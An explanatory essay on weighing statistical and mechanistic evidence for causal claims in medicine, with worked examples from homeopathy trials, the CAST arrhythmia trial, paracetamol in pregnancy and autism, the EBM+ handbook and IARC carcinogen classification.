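Hill spoke only 12 years after Watson and Crick proposed the structure of DNA. Fedak and colleagues restate his viewpoints for a time when researchers can observe many of the steps between exposure and disease. Consistency, for example, can now include agreement between different kinds of research. The body turns benzene into hydroquinone, which causes changes in human cells like those in early acute myeloid leukaemia. Fedak and colleagues think this evidence reduces the need for more studies of exposed workers. Molecular research can also help when studies of people disagree, as they did about whether swallowing hexavalent chromium causes cancer.

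Mechanistic evidence can also complicate causal judgments. Asbestos damages cells in the laboratory even at low doses, but the body can remove the damaged cells, so a gradient in cell damage does not necessarily lead to a gradient in disease.

The restatement makes double counting easier. Fedak and colleagues find a role for molecular or laboratory evidence under every viewpoint except strength, so one well-studied mechanism could seem to satisfy eight of the nine. They recognise part of this danger, and warn that researchers may interpret each viewpoint in whatever way suits the data. Their treatment of strength is also worse than Hill's, because they say the accepted measure of it is now statistical significance rather than the size of the association. A very large study can make a tiny association significant even though a weak confounder could explain it, whereas Cornfield's reply to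 Fisher worked because the association between smoking and lung cancer was large.

### Hill's viewpoints in GRADE

Reviewers who use GRADE rate their certainty in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and other studies at low, and reviewers then move the rating up or down. Shimonovich and colleagues compared GRADE with each of Hill's viewpoints.

| Viewpoint | Treatment in GRADE |
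|---|---|
| Strength | A large effect, such as a doubling of risk, can raise the rating of non-randomised studies |
| Consistency | Unexplained differences between studies lower the rating; agreement does not raise it, since all the studies may share a bias |
| Specificity | Omitted |
| Temporality | Not rated separately, but randomised trials guarantee it |
| Biological gradient | Can raise the rating of non-randomised studies |
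| Plausibility | No category of its own |
| Coherence | Omitted, though GRADE's developers disagree |
| Experiment | Built into the higher starting point for randomised trials |
| Analogy | Omitted in Hill's sense |

GRADE's developers say that it covers coherence through "indirectness", the category for evidence about the wrong patients, treatments or outcomes. Shimonovich and colleagues reply that indirectness concerns how well the studies match the question, whereas coherence concerns how well the answer fits other knowledge, including research on other questions. Their argument is stronger, because assessing indirectness would not prompt a reviewer to raise the objection to Fisher's gene.

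*Biological plausibility in environmental health systematic reviews* (2022), a paper on extending GRADE, places plausibility under indirectness too. It divides plausibility into two parts, whether results from animals or cells carry over to people and how certain we are of the mechanism, but leaves open how reviewers should use the second. The German Nutrition Society has adopted a simple version, described in *Dietary carbohydrate intake and health-related outcomes* (2025), in which reviewers lower the rating by one level if an association is biologically implausible.

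Indirectness can only lower a rating. CDC's *ACIP GRADE handbook*, written for the panel that advises the US government on vaccines, lists three reasons to raise a rating: a strong association, a dose-response gradient, and confounding that would have worked against the result. It does not list a well-established mechanism. If chemists had identified the carcinogen in the nickel refinery and shown exactly how it acted, that would not have raised the rating of the evidence from the workers.

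Savitz would instead rate the studies of people on their methods alone, have biologists rate the biology, and combine the two only at the end. *The multiple sclerosis exposome* (2026), a review of possible environmental causes of multiple sclerosis, keeps the two ratings separate. One large study linked infection with the Epstein-Barr virus to a 32-fold increase in risk, and the review rates the epidemiological evidence for the virus as "very strong" and, in another column, its biological plausibility as "very high". Readers who doubt the laboratory work can then discount it without reassessing the studies of patients.

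## Deciding what to believe when statistics and mechanism disagree

Rating statistics and mechanism separately makes it easier to see when they conflict. When a trial appears to show that a treatment works, but established science leaves no credible way for it to work, the trial result is most likely wrong. When a well-made trial finds that a treatment with a credible mechanism harms or kills people, the prediction drawn from the mechanism was probably wrong.

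### How far a positive trial should move us

The example of the 10,000 drugs showed that a positive trial means less when few of the drugs tested work. Bayes' theorem gives the general formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × (power ÷ false-positive rate)

Odds are the probability that the treatment works divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 1 in 5 is odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are those before the trial and the posterior odds those after a positive result. Power is the probability of a positive result if the treatment works, and the false-positive rate is the probability of one if it doesn't. With the conventional values of 0.8 and 0.05, a positive trial multiplies the odds by 16. (The 0.05 counts significant results in either direction. Counting only those that favour the treatment would halve it and double the multiplier.)

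| Treatment (invented priors) | Probability before the trial | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug similar to others that work | 1 in 5 | 1 to 4 | 16 to 4 | 80% |
| A remedy that conflicts with basic chemistry | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 16 to 9,999 | 0.16% |

The same trial result can make one treatment likely to work and leave another almost certainly useless. In *Divine intervention?*, Jørgensen, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009) find trials of prayer and homeopathy less convincing than an equally significant trial of a new anti-inflammatory drug that resembles existing ones and has worked in animals.

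Bias lowers the multiplier. Suppose it makes one in five otherwise negative trials positive. Power rises slightly, to 0.84, but the false-positive rate rises from 0.05 to 0.24, so the multiplier falls from 16 to 3.5. After a positive trial, the probability that the plausible drug works is then 47% instead of 80%.

Repeating a trial may do little for an incredible remedy if the design could have a hidden flaw. If the trials are independent and unbiased, their effects on the odds multiply, so four positive results would raise the odds 65,536-fold and take the remedy from 1 in 10,000 to about 87%. But if there is a 1 in 100 chance that the design makes inert treatments look effective every time, an inert remedy has at least a 1 in 100 chance of passing every trial, however many there are. Together the trials can then multiply the odds by at most 100, which leaves the incredible remedy at about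 1%, though the plausible drug can still reach 96%. A small doubt about the design therefore hardly matters for an ordinary drug but keeps an incredible remedy improbable, and only trials of a different design can remove that doubt.

### Homeopathy

In 2005 Aijing Shang and colleagues compared 110 placebo-controlled trials of homeopathy with 110 trials of conventional medicine for the same kinds of disorder and outcome. Half the trials had 65 participants or fewer. In both groups, smaller and lower-quality trials showed more benefit than larger and higher-quality ones, as one would expect if bias were inflating the results. Shang and colleagues therefore analysed the large, higher-quality trials separately.

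| | Trials of higher quality | Large trials among these | Odds ratio in the large ones (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeopathy | 21 of 110 | 8 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.19) |
| Conventional medicine | 9 of 110 | 6 | 0.58 (0.39 to 0.85) |

They concluded that the evidence for a specific effect of homeopathy was weak and that the results fitted a placebo effect.

Critics replied that the result depends on which trials one includes. The encyclopedia site EncycloSearch describes a re-analysis of the 21 higher-quality homeopathy trials. Four concerned muscle soreness and consistently found no benefit. The other 17 show a significant effect overall, mainly because of two trials on flu-like illnesses. The critics suggest that homeopathy may work for some conditions and not others.

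They are right that eight trials are not many. The two confidence intervals in the table overlap, so these trials alone can't exclude a modest benefit from homeopathy. But anyone who can drop a condition after seeing its results has a good chance of finding an effect in an inert treatment. If the significant result for the 17 trials has a multiplier of 3.5, as in the example of bias, it raises a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,000, and a prior of 1 in 5 to almost even odds. So most of the disagreement comes from the prior, and the low prior is justified here because many of the remedies contain none of the original substance.

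If homeopathic remedies are inert, trials of them show how much apparent benefit bias and chance can produce on their own. Small trials of conventional drugs deserve the same suspicion when they have the same weaknesses.

### Prayers said after the outcome

In *Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes*, Leibovici (2001) used the records of all 3,393 adults found to have a bloodstream infection at a university hospital between 1990 and 1996. In July 2000 he randomly assigned the patients to two groups, and someone said a prayer for the recovery of one group.

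| Outcome | Prayer (1,691 patients) | No prayer (1,702 patients) | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 475 (28.1%) | 514 (30.2%) | No |
| Length of stay | Shorter | Longer | Yes (P = 0.01) |
| Duration of fever | Shorter | Longer | Yes (P = 0.04) |

The design was better than that of any ordinary trial in one respect, because the patients had all gone home or died years before the random draw, so no doctor or nurse could have treated the groups differently. If the analysis was honest, the remaining explanation is chance. With three independent outcomes, the probability that at least one will be significant at the 5% level by chance is about 14%. These outcomes were not independent, since patients with long fevers tend to stay in hospital longer, so two significant results out of three are less remarkable than they look.

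The paper recommended considering such prayer for clinical practice. It appeared in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, which traditionally includes jokes, and Leibovici later called it a "non-study" because he held that no result can change an infinitesimal prior. Jørgensen and colleagues report that a review for Cochrane, an organisation known for its strict reviews of trials, nevertheless took it at face value and pooled it with other trials of prayer. His study carried 75% of the weight in the analysis of deaths and made the combined result statistically significant. The reviewers didn't mention that the prayers came after the deaths, and a checklist that covers only randomisation and blinding would not have prompted them to.

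### The argument over priors

Supporters of "science-based medicine" think that EBM should consider a treatment's prior plausibility. Ernst proposes, among other things, that reviewers demand more and better evidence for an implausible treatment, as the formula implies, and that researchers explain how a treatment could work without contradicting science before they start an expensive trial. Otherwise patients take part in trials likely to produce either nothing or a misleading positive result.

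Critics usually reply that priors have also led people to reject true findings, as when Semmelweis's colleagues used the theory of bad air to dismiss his results. This is a serious objection to refusing trials, because no evidence can then correct a wrong prior, but a weaker objection to discounting results. Using the multiplier of 16, a doctor who gave hand-washing a prior of only 1 in 100 should have reached 14% after one positive study and 72% after a second, independent one. By that standard, Semmelweis's colleagues could reasonably have been sceptical at first, but they should have asked for the study to be repeated elsewhere.

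The objection does show that very low priors need special justification. A prior of 1 in 10,000 is reasonable if the treatment conflicts with science that has survived many independent tests, as the chemistry of dilution has. The theory of bad air had no comparable record. Reviewers can reduce the risk by choosing a prior before they see the results and reporting the strength of the trial separately, so readers with a different prior can do their own calculation.

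Leaving priors out altogether isn't neutral. *The evidence that evidence-based medicine omits* (2013) points out that researchers often need evidence of mechanisms to set up and evaluate a randomised trial. They have to decide which doses, patients and outcomes to study, and each choice depends on an opinion about how the treatment might work.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress extra beats beginning in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. They hoped this would prevent sudden deaths, but according to Wiki Journal Club, the trials of the 1970s and 1980s were too small to be conclusive.

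The investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first looked for a drug, out of three, that suppressed each patient's extra heartbeats. They randomised only the patients for whom they found one, about three quarters of the 2,309 recruited by March 1989, to receive either that drug or a placebo. So every patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug with a steadier heartbeat, the first step of the proposed mechanism.

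In 1989 the investigators stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final number of deaths, and Wiki Journal Club breaks them down by cause.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause, over an average of ten months | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
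| Deaths from irregular heartbeats, or cardiac arrests | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Deaths from shock after another heart attack | 1.5% | 0.4% |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye call the interim results especially surprising because these patients began with only a moderate risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat.

The prior probability that the drugs would help was high, but the evidence from the deaths was strong enough to outweigh it. By a rough calculation, this pattern of deaths is more than 100,000 times as likely if the drugs double the death rate as if they prevent a quarter of deaths. A doctor who had been 99% sure of the benefit, and considered only these two possibilities, should have concluded that harm was at least 1,000 times as probable as benefit.

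*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) describes the mechanisms behind the excess deaths as "unknown". It reports no difference between the groups in non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure or further heart attacks, so monitoring these would not have revealed the danger. The investigators were right to stop without waiting for an explanation. This is a problem for anyone who would require a known mechanism before accepting a causal claim, but not for the Russo-Williamson thesis, which requires only that some mechanism exists.

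### Masking

Masking occurs when one route by which a treatment acts cancels or reverses the effect expected from another. The hypothetical heart drug, for example, prevented 20 deaths per 1,000 patients by one route but caused 30 by a second. If the two numbers were equal, a trial would show no net effect on deaths, although both mechanisms would be real.

Masking may have occurred in the arrhythmia trial. Suppressing the extra beats may have saved some patients while the drugs killed more by another route. Alternatively, the extra beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart, so that suppressing them saved nobody. Encainide's net effect is harmful either way, so the difference matters little to a patient offered it, but it matters a great deal to someone developing the next drug. Suppressing the beats with a safer drug might save lives if the first explanation is right, but would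 achieve nothing if the second is.

Researchers can sometimes uncover masking by finding patients in whom only one route operates. Suppose the 30 deaths per 1,000 caused by the invented drug all occur among the half of patients who have scarred heart muscle. The drug then causes 60 deaths per 1,000 in that half and none in the other, while preventing 20 per 1,000 in each. Patients without scarring should therefore take it.

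A company can use masking to excuse almost any failed treatment, since it can always propose an opposing route or search the data for a subgroup that did well. The explanation deserves belief only if it correctly predicts which patients will benefit in a new trial and there is separate evidence of the opposing route. Until then, doctors should go by the net effect.

### Paracetamol in pregnancy and autism

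In September 2025, President Trump and senior US health officials linked autism to the use of paracetamol (acetaminophen, sold as Tylenol) in pregnancy. They drew on a review by Prada and colleagues (2025), who found the evidence consistent with an association between the drug and disorders such as autism and ADHD. The reviewers wanted doctors to advise pregnant women to limit its use. Of the 46 studies in the review, 27 reported a positive association, nine reported no association and four reported a protective one, according to HealthDay's *Prenatal exposure to acetaminophen may affect infants brain* (2025).

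Tunnicliffe, Cumpston and colleagues (2026), in *Paracetamol in Pregnancy*, object to counting studies in this way. Women take paracetamol for fever, infection or pain, and fever and infection may themselves affect the baby's brain. Suppose a study would find a positive association 80% of the time if the drug causes autism, and 60% of the time if only the illness does. A positive study then multiplies the odds that the drug causes autism by only about 1.3, which would raise a prior probability from 20% to 25%, and another study with the same confounder adds hardly anything.

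Researchers compare siblings whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not the other. Siblings share a mother, a home and about half their genes, so the comparison removes much of the confounding by family background. It doesn't remove confounding by a fever the mother had in only one of the pregnancies.

| Study | Children | Ordinary comparison | Sibling comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2024 | 2.48 million | Positive association | No association |
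| Taiwan, March 2026 | 2.09 million | ADHD about 12% more common, autism somewhat less than that | No association |
| Denmark, April 2026 | 1.51 million | Autism 3% more common, not significant | Autism 9% more common, not significant |

A Hong Kong study published in June 2026 also found no association among siblings, according to HealthDay's *Study reveals no link between prenatal acetaminophen and autism or ADHD* (2026). *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment* pools the sibling studies and gives an odds ratio for autism of 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.03).

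These studies have weaknesses too. Many women buy paracetamol without a prescription, so records miss them. The Swedish records show use in about 7.5% of pregnancies, whereas other studies find about 50%. *Danish study finds acetaminophen exposure not associated with increased autism risk* (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026) reports that only 2.1% of the children in the Danish study had mothers with a prescription. Some children counted as unexposed were therefore exposed, which tends to hide a true effect.

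The Taiwanese researchers found that the results depended on which sibling had been exposed to paracetamol, as ScienceBlog's *The Paracetamol Question That Two Million Babies Cannot Quite Answer* explains. When only the older sibling had been exposed, that child was 33% more likely than the younger one to have ADHD and 75% more likely to have autism. When only the younger had been exposed, the medical reference service epocrates gives ratios of 0.75 for ADHD and 0.74 for autism, which would suggest that the drug protected them. No plausible mechanism would make the drug harm older siblings and protect younger ones.

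A difference between older and younger siblings that has nothing to do with the drug could produce this pattern. Let d be the factor by which the drug multiplies the rate of diagnosis, and b the ratio of diagnoses in older siblings to those in younger ones. The two comparisons measure d × b and d ÷ b, so their product is d squared. For ADHD, 1.33 × 0.75 is almost exactly 1, so d is 1 and the drug has no effect. For autism, d is about 1.14, but the margin of error easily includes 1. The calculation assumes that b is the same in both kinds of family, which may be false. For example, an older child's diagnosis might change what the mother does in her next pregnancy. The researchers conclude that the sibling comparison has unidentified biases and can't settle the matter.

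Proposed mechanisms by which acetaminophen in pregnancy could cause autism or ADHD include oxidative stress and interference with hormones. *Acetaminophen's Role in Autism and ADHD* also proposes damage to mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. The drug crosses the placenta, and *Gestational Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Toxicity Induces Behavioral and Structural Brain Defects in Rats* reports harm in animals. This evidence makes the claim far more credible than homeopathy, but toxicity in rats is weak evidence about a pregnant woman who takes a few tablets for a fever.

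The mechanisms also affect how to interpret the sibling studies. If the drug acts through a process that siblings partly share, such as oxidative stress, comparing siblings could make a true effect look smaller. Tunnicliffe and colleagues accept this possibility but note that it depends on a causal pathway that nobody has established. The claim that such a pathway hides an effect needs its own evidence, as the claim of masking does.

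The latest review, described by Dolan (2026) in *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen*, found that the associations shrank in the best evidence, though small ones remained in some analyses. Amorim, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *Comments on*, attribute one of these, a pooled 18% increase in the odds of autism, to a single figure that the reviewers had copied wrongly. As of late 2026, nobody has established that paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism. A large effect is unlikely. The Danish researchers think an increase of more than 12% is unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible.

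### Rules for each combination

In the table, "strong statistics" means large studies of more than one design that agree and leave no serious rival explanation. An "incredible mechanism" is one that would contradict well-tested science. An unknown mechanism, like that of the nickel hazard Hill described, doesn't count as incredible.

| Statistics | Credible mechanism | Incredible mechanism |
|---|---|---|
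| Strong, and show the effect | Accept the causal claim | Withhold belief and look for a flaw that the studies share. Accept the claim if the effect survives new designs and sceptical investigators, and then reconsider the science |
| Strong, and show no effect or the opposite one | Believe the statistics about the net effect. Treat masking as a hypothesis to test | Reject the claim |
| Weak | Treat the claim as a hypothesis, and do a study that removes the main rival explanation | Reject the claim for now, and don't repeat the same kind of study |

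When the statistics are weak but the mechanism is credible, people may still want to take precautions, which can themselves cause harm. Avoiding paracetamol during pregnancy, for example, can mean leaving a fever untreated, which carries risks, or taking other painkillers that can harm the fetus. The Highland County Press' *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy* reports that the US Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine still recommends paracetamol as the first choice for pain and fever in pregnancy. This is reasonable because the harms of the alternatives are better documented.

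## Grading mechanistic evidence and combining it with clinical studies

Sorting mechanisms into credible and incredible is enough for extreme cases such as homeopathy, but most mechanisms have some supporting evidence and some gaps. The EBM+ consortium's handbook, *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* by Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues (2018), provides a finer scale and a rule for combining the grade of a mechanism with the grade of a correlation.

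### The EBM+ procedure

Reviewers first write down the causal claim, including the level of the treatment or exposure and how researchers measured the outcome. If clinical studies alone establish the claim, the reviewers can stop there, but Parkkinen and colleagues think this is rare.

Otherwise, they turn to the second condition of the Russo-Williamson thesis, that some mechanism accounts for the correlation, which the handbook calls the general mechanistic claim. They test it through specific hypotheses about how the cause might work. They can usually find at least one in the discussion section of a clinical study, and others come from laboratory research or clinical experience. The hypotheses should include mechanisms that could mask the effect. For example, radiotherapy for a large goitre might shrink the swelling but also scar the throat.

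Next, the reviewers turn each hypothesis into questions for a literature search, leaving out any steps that are already established. For example, aspirin helps to prevent heart disease by blocking enzymes called COX, and it also seems to prevent some cancers. Whether it prevents cancer by blocking the same enzymes is contested, so the reviewers would search for evidence on that. They record which studies they excluded and why, and experts in the field check that nobody has picked only convenient studies.

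The reviewers judge each study they find in three stages:

- **Method.** They ask how well scientists understand the technique and its typical errors, and how closely the experimental system resembles a human being. A study rarely does well on both, because the best-understood systems, such as simple cell cultures, tend to be the least like a person.
- **Implementation.** They check whether the researchers guarded against those typical errors, such as false features that an imaging technique can create.
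- **Stability of results.** They check whether independent methods give the same answer, whether similar studies agree, and whether the mechanism still operates when conditions change.

They then rate the quality of the whole body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, according to how likely further research would be to change their confidence in the claim. Quality is therefore different from confidence, and the status of a claim depends on both. For example, a reviewer might be 75% confident in a claim while knowing that one more study could move that figure to 50% or 100%.

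| Status | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Established | High confidence in the claim, from high-quality evidence |
| Provisionally established | High confidence, from moderate-quality evidence |
| Arguable | Much more confidence in the claim than in its denial, from evidence of at least moderate quality; or high confidence, from low-quality evidence |
| Speculative | Anything that fits none of the other levels |
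| Arguably false | The same as "arguable", but against the claim |
| Provisionally ruled out | The same as "provisionally established", but against the claim |
| Ruled out | The same as "established", but against the claim |

### The combination rule

The reviewers first combine what clinical studies and mechanistic studies each indicate about the mechanism into one status for the general mechanistic claim. The handbook gives a result for every pair of levels. Some of them are:

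| Status of the mechanism from clinical studies | Mechanistic studies: established | Mechanistic studies: arguable | Mechanistic studies: speculative | Mechanistic studies: ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Established | Established | Established | Speculative |
| Arguable | Established | Provisionally established | Arguable | Ruled out |
| Speculative | Established | Arguable | Speculative | Ruled out |

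In the table, two bodies of evidence that each make a mechanism arguable together make it provisionally established. This is reasonable if the two are unlikely to share an error, which reviewers should check before they use the table.

The reviewers then apply the main rule:

status of "A causes B" = the lower of (1) the status of the correlation and (2) the status of the general mechanistic claim

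If the correlation is arguable and the mechanism is provisionally ruled out, for instance, the causal claim is provisionally ruled out.

Reviewers can easily misapply this rule by skipping the first step. In the nickel refinery that Hill described, the correlation was established, but laboratory research provided hardly any evidence about the mechanism. A reviewer who looked only at that research would grade the mechanism, and therefore the causal claim, as speculative. But the deaths among the workers were strong evidence that some mechanism existed, and counting them raises both grades to established. Parkkinen and colleagues warn against the same mistake when a drug has excellent trials but poor laboratory evidence.

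Taking the lower status makes sense because the probability that two claims are both true can't exceed the probability of the less probable one. It can be lower, though. If the correlation and the mechanism each have a probability of 80% and are independent, the probability of both is 64%. In practice, evidence for one usually supports the other, so the probability of both would lie between 64% and 80%. The lower status is therefore an upper limit, and reviewers who treat it as an estimate will sometimes rate the causal claim too highly.

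### Benzo[a]pyrene from start to finish

The handbook's most detailed example is the claim that benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical found in soot and cigarette smoke, causes cancer in humans. IARC's reviewers had no studies of people exposed to benzo[a]pyrene alone. Studies of smokers show a correlation, but smokers also inhale many other harmful chemicals. The claim would be speculative if it rested only on human studies.

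There are two main hypotheses about the mechanism. In one, a diol epoxide binds to DNA. In the other, the body oxidises benzo[a]pyrene into a different reactive form that binds to DNA. The question for the literature search is whether either process produces DNA adducts (chemicals bound to DNA) of a kind associated with tumours.

Benzo[a]pyrene caused cancer in all eight animal species the reviewers considered. Both processes produce adducts at places in the DNA where cancers are known to start. Experiments on human cells show similar activity, and there is evidence of adducts in people. Nobody has found a difference between humans and the animals that would protect humans. The reviewers can therefore grade the mechanism in humans as established.

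They still need a correlation in humans, which they infer from the animals. Under the handbook's rule for this step, a claim that is speculative based on human studies alone becomes established if causation in the animals and the similarity of the mechanisms are both established. Both are established here, so the claim that benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in humans is established too. IARC reached the same conclusion.

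The conclusion is convincing, but taking the lower of the two grades added no protection here. Both grades depend on the judgement that the chemical acts in people as it does in animals, so if that judgement were wrong, both would have to be lowered. The adducts found in people are valuable because they directly support that judgement.

### How IARC combines its evidence

Strong mechanistic evidence has played an increasing role in IARC's evaluations since 1991, according to the preamble to its volume 135, so IARC did not get the idea of using mechanisms from EBM+. When IARC revised its preamble in 2019, its advisers recommended still more emphasis on mechanisms (IARC 2019).

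Under the current rules, separate groups of experts grade the human studies, the animal studies and the mechanistic evidence. "Limited" human evidence means that a causal interpretation is credible but the experts can't confidently exclude chance, bias or confounding. The whole panel then combines the grades in a single step, a change that *The IARC Monographs* (2019) presents as one of the main improvements. Schubauer-Berigan (2019), in *Revised Preamble for the IARC Monographs*, sets out the combinations in a chart, and together with IARC's preamble they come to this:

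| Human studies | Animal studies | Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Less than sufficient | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | Group 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Not needed | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Group 2A |
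| Less than sufficient | Any | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to the same mechanistic class as a known or probable carcinogen | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Not strong | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Not strong in human cells or tissues | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the mechanism in animals does not operate in humans | Group 3, not classifiable |
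| Any other combination | | | Group 3 |

Volume 135, on the industrial chemicals PFOA and PFOS, shows how mechanistic evidence can raise a classification. The human evidence on PFOA was limited, but the animal evidence was sufficient and the mechanistic evidence from exposed people was strong, so PFOA went into Group 1. The human evidence on PFOS was inadequate and the animal evidence limited, which would normally mean Group 3, but strong mechanistic evidence moved it to Group 2B.

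Mechanistic evidence can also lower a classification. In 1999, under earlier rules, IARC moved the sweetener saccharin from Group 2B to Group 3 because it causes bladder tumours in rats through a process in rat urine that does not occur in people.

IARC's rules differ from the handbook's in two ways. Sufficient human evidence puts an agent in Group 1 whatever the mechanistic evidence, so IARC does not take the lower of two grades. IARC also has no equivalent of "ruled out". The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, complains that IARC will never conclude that an agent is not a hazard, however much evidence there is. The Council has an obvious interest, but it is right that "not classifiable" covers both agents that nobody has studied and agents that researchers have studied thoroughly and found harmless.

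### The mobile-phone evaluation

In 2011 IARC evaluated radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, which include the signals from mobile phones, under the preamble then in force. The panel made three separate judgements:

- The human evidence was limited, because bias could have explained the correlation between heavy phone use and two tumours, glioma (in the brain) and acoustic neuroma (a benign tumour of the nerve between the ear and the brain). A minority of the panel thought the evidence was inadequate.
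- The animal evidence was limited.
- The mechanistic evidence was weak.

The panel put the fields in Group 2B, for which limited human evidence is enough by itself. The mechanistic evidence was too weak to raise the classification, but its weakness did not lower it.

The same three judgements would put the fields in Group 2B under the 2019 rules. If the mechanistic evidence became strong or the animal evidence became sufficient, the fields would move up to Group 2A. If a future panel agreed with the minority about the human studies and nothing else changed, the fields would drop to Group 3.

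The handbook's procedure gives a similar answer. Parkkinen and colleagues treat "limited" human evidence as roughly equivalent to provisionally established, and "weak" mechanistic evidence as arguable or speculative. The causal claim takes the lower of the two ratings, so it is either arguable (their equivalent of Group 2B) or speculative (their equivalent of Group 3). The two systems therefore agree only if the mechanism is rated arguable.

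### How much work it takes

In *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+*, Williamson (2021) answers the objection that grading mechanistic studies is impractical by pointing to IARC. He describes a March 2018 meeting at which IARC evaluated three chemicals, including styrene, which is used to make plastics.

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 6 |
| Human studies | 10 |
| Animal studies | 4 |
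| Mechanistic studies | 15 |

The meeting lasted eight days, after about a year of preparation, and the participants then spent more than a year finishing the report. The mechanistic group was larger than the human and animal groups combined. IARC has completed over a thousand evaluations, so an international agency can clearly do this work, but it is less clear that a hospital committee or a small guideline panel could.

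Williamson replies that EBM+ would be less work than IARC's system, because reviewers grade mechanistic studies only when clinical studies are not enough. But the handbook says clinical studies are rarely enough, so this would not save much. Reviewers would probably save more work by searching only for studies of the contested steps in a mechanism.

He also looked for examples outside the study of harmful exposures and found few. A 2018 review of melatonin searched systematically for possible mechanisms but did not combine them with the trial results. Reviews of whether Zika causes birth defects considered mechanisms in different ways and reached different conclusions.

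### Trying the procedure on coronavirus treatments

Auker-Howlett tested the handbook's procedure on a treatment for Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease with a recorded death rate of about 35%. The treatment combined ribavirin, an antiviral drug, with interferons, which are proteins the immune system uses against viruses. He graded three mechanistic studies.

| Study | Result | Main weaknesses | Quality |
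|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey cells infected with the MERS virus | The combination worked with about an eighth of the ribavirin and a sixteenth of the interferon needed when each was used alone | No clear control group or statistical analysis | Moderate |
| Six infected macaques, three of them treated | Treated animals had less virus and less lung damage | Macaques get only a mild form of the disease | Low to moderate |
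| Human intestinal cells infected with the related SARS virus | The combination worked at much lower doses than either drug alone | A different virus, and not lung tissue | Low to moderate |

Auker-Howlett rated the evidence as low quality overall, mainly because the patients who need treatment have severe disease and the macaques did not. But he had fairly high confidence in the mechanism, since all three studies suggested that the drugs stop the virus from multiplying. Under the handbook's definitions, the mechanism was therefore arguable. The few clinical studies were poor and showed no consistent benefit, so he put the correlation somewhere between arguably false and provisionally ruled out. The causal claim got the same status as the correlation, since it was lower than the mechanism's.

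He also considered masking, and compared the combination of interferon and ribavirin with mycophenolic acid. Mycophenolic acid stops the MERS virus in cells at even lower concentrations, but doctors give it to transplant patients to suppress their immune systems, and that effect could harm someone fighting a virus. A hidden mechanism of this kind seemed less likely for interferon and ribavirin, because they had already proved useful against hepatitis C in people.

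The exercise exposed a flaw in the handbook. It says not to grade the mechanism if the correlation is no better than speculative, so reviewers who followed it would have stopped early. But other laboratory studies suggested that interferon works only if patients get it soon after infection. In one of the clinical studies, the median patient waited 18 days for treatment, whereas the median time from first symptoms to death was 11.5 days. The clinical studies might therefore have missed a real benefit. Auker-Howlett proposes that reviewers should grade the mechanism unless the correlation is ruled out, because the result can help them decide what to study next. This change is sensible and would not affect the verdict on the treatment.

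Aronson, Auker-Howlett and colleagues (2020) extended the discussion to Covid-19 in *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions*. According to Ghiara (2021), in *Making Best Use of the Available Evidence*, they covered treatments, monitoring drugs for harm, public health measures and vaccination programmes. For example, high blood pressure is a risk factor for severe Covid-19, but the mechanisms involved are complex, so a single promising pathway would be a poor reason to change patients' blood pressure drugs. The 2020 paper makes a good case that doctors needed to examine such mechanisms. It could not test whether doing so led to better decisions about vaccination, because the vaccines were still in development.

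### Selective searching and disagreement between assessors

Mechanistic studies are hard to find because databases index them less systematically than trials, and this makes it easy to collect only the favourable ones. The handbook's safeguards are sound, but it doesn't always follow them. It advises excluding publications without original data, yet its example about whether probiotics prevent tooth decay uses four review articles, at least two of which relied on the same evidence. It concludes that probiotics probably do prevent decay, even though the reviews of trials it cites found the clinical evidence insufficient. It acknowledges that the search was not systematic. Auker-Howlett chose the three studies that had suggested that the two MERS drugs work well together, which is a good way to test the grading but not to find out whether the treatment works.

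Different assessors might also give different grades. Auker-Howlett says a more cautious reviewer might call the MERS mechanism speculative rather than arguable, and he could not settle on one grade for the correlation. He also found it unclear whether some of the handbook's criteria are meant to change the quality of the evidence or the reviewer's confidence in the claim.

Such disagreements matter only when they concern whichever is weaker, the evidence for the correlation or the evidence for the mechanism. Moving the MERS mechanism from arguable to speculative would make no difference, because the correlation had a lower status than either. The same disagreement would change the verdict for a drug with an established correlation and a doubtful mechanism.

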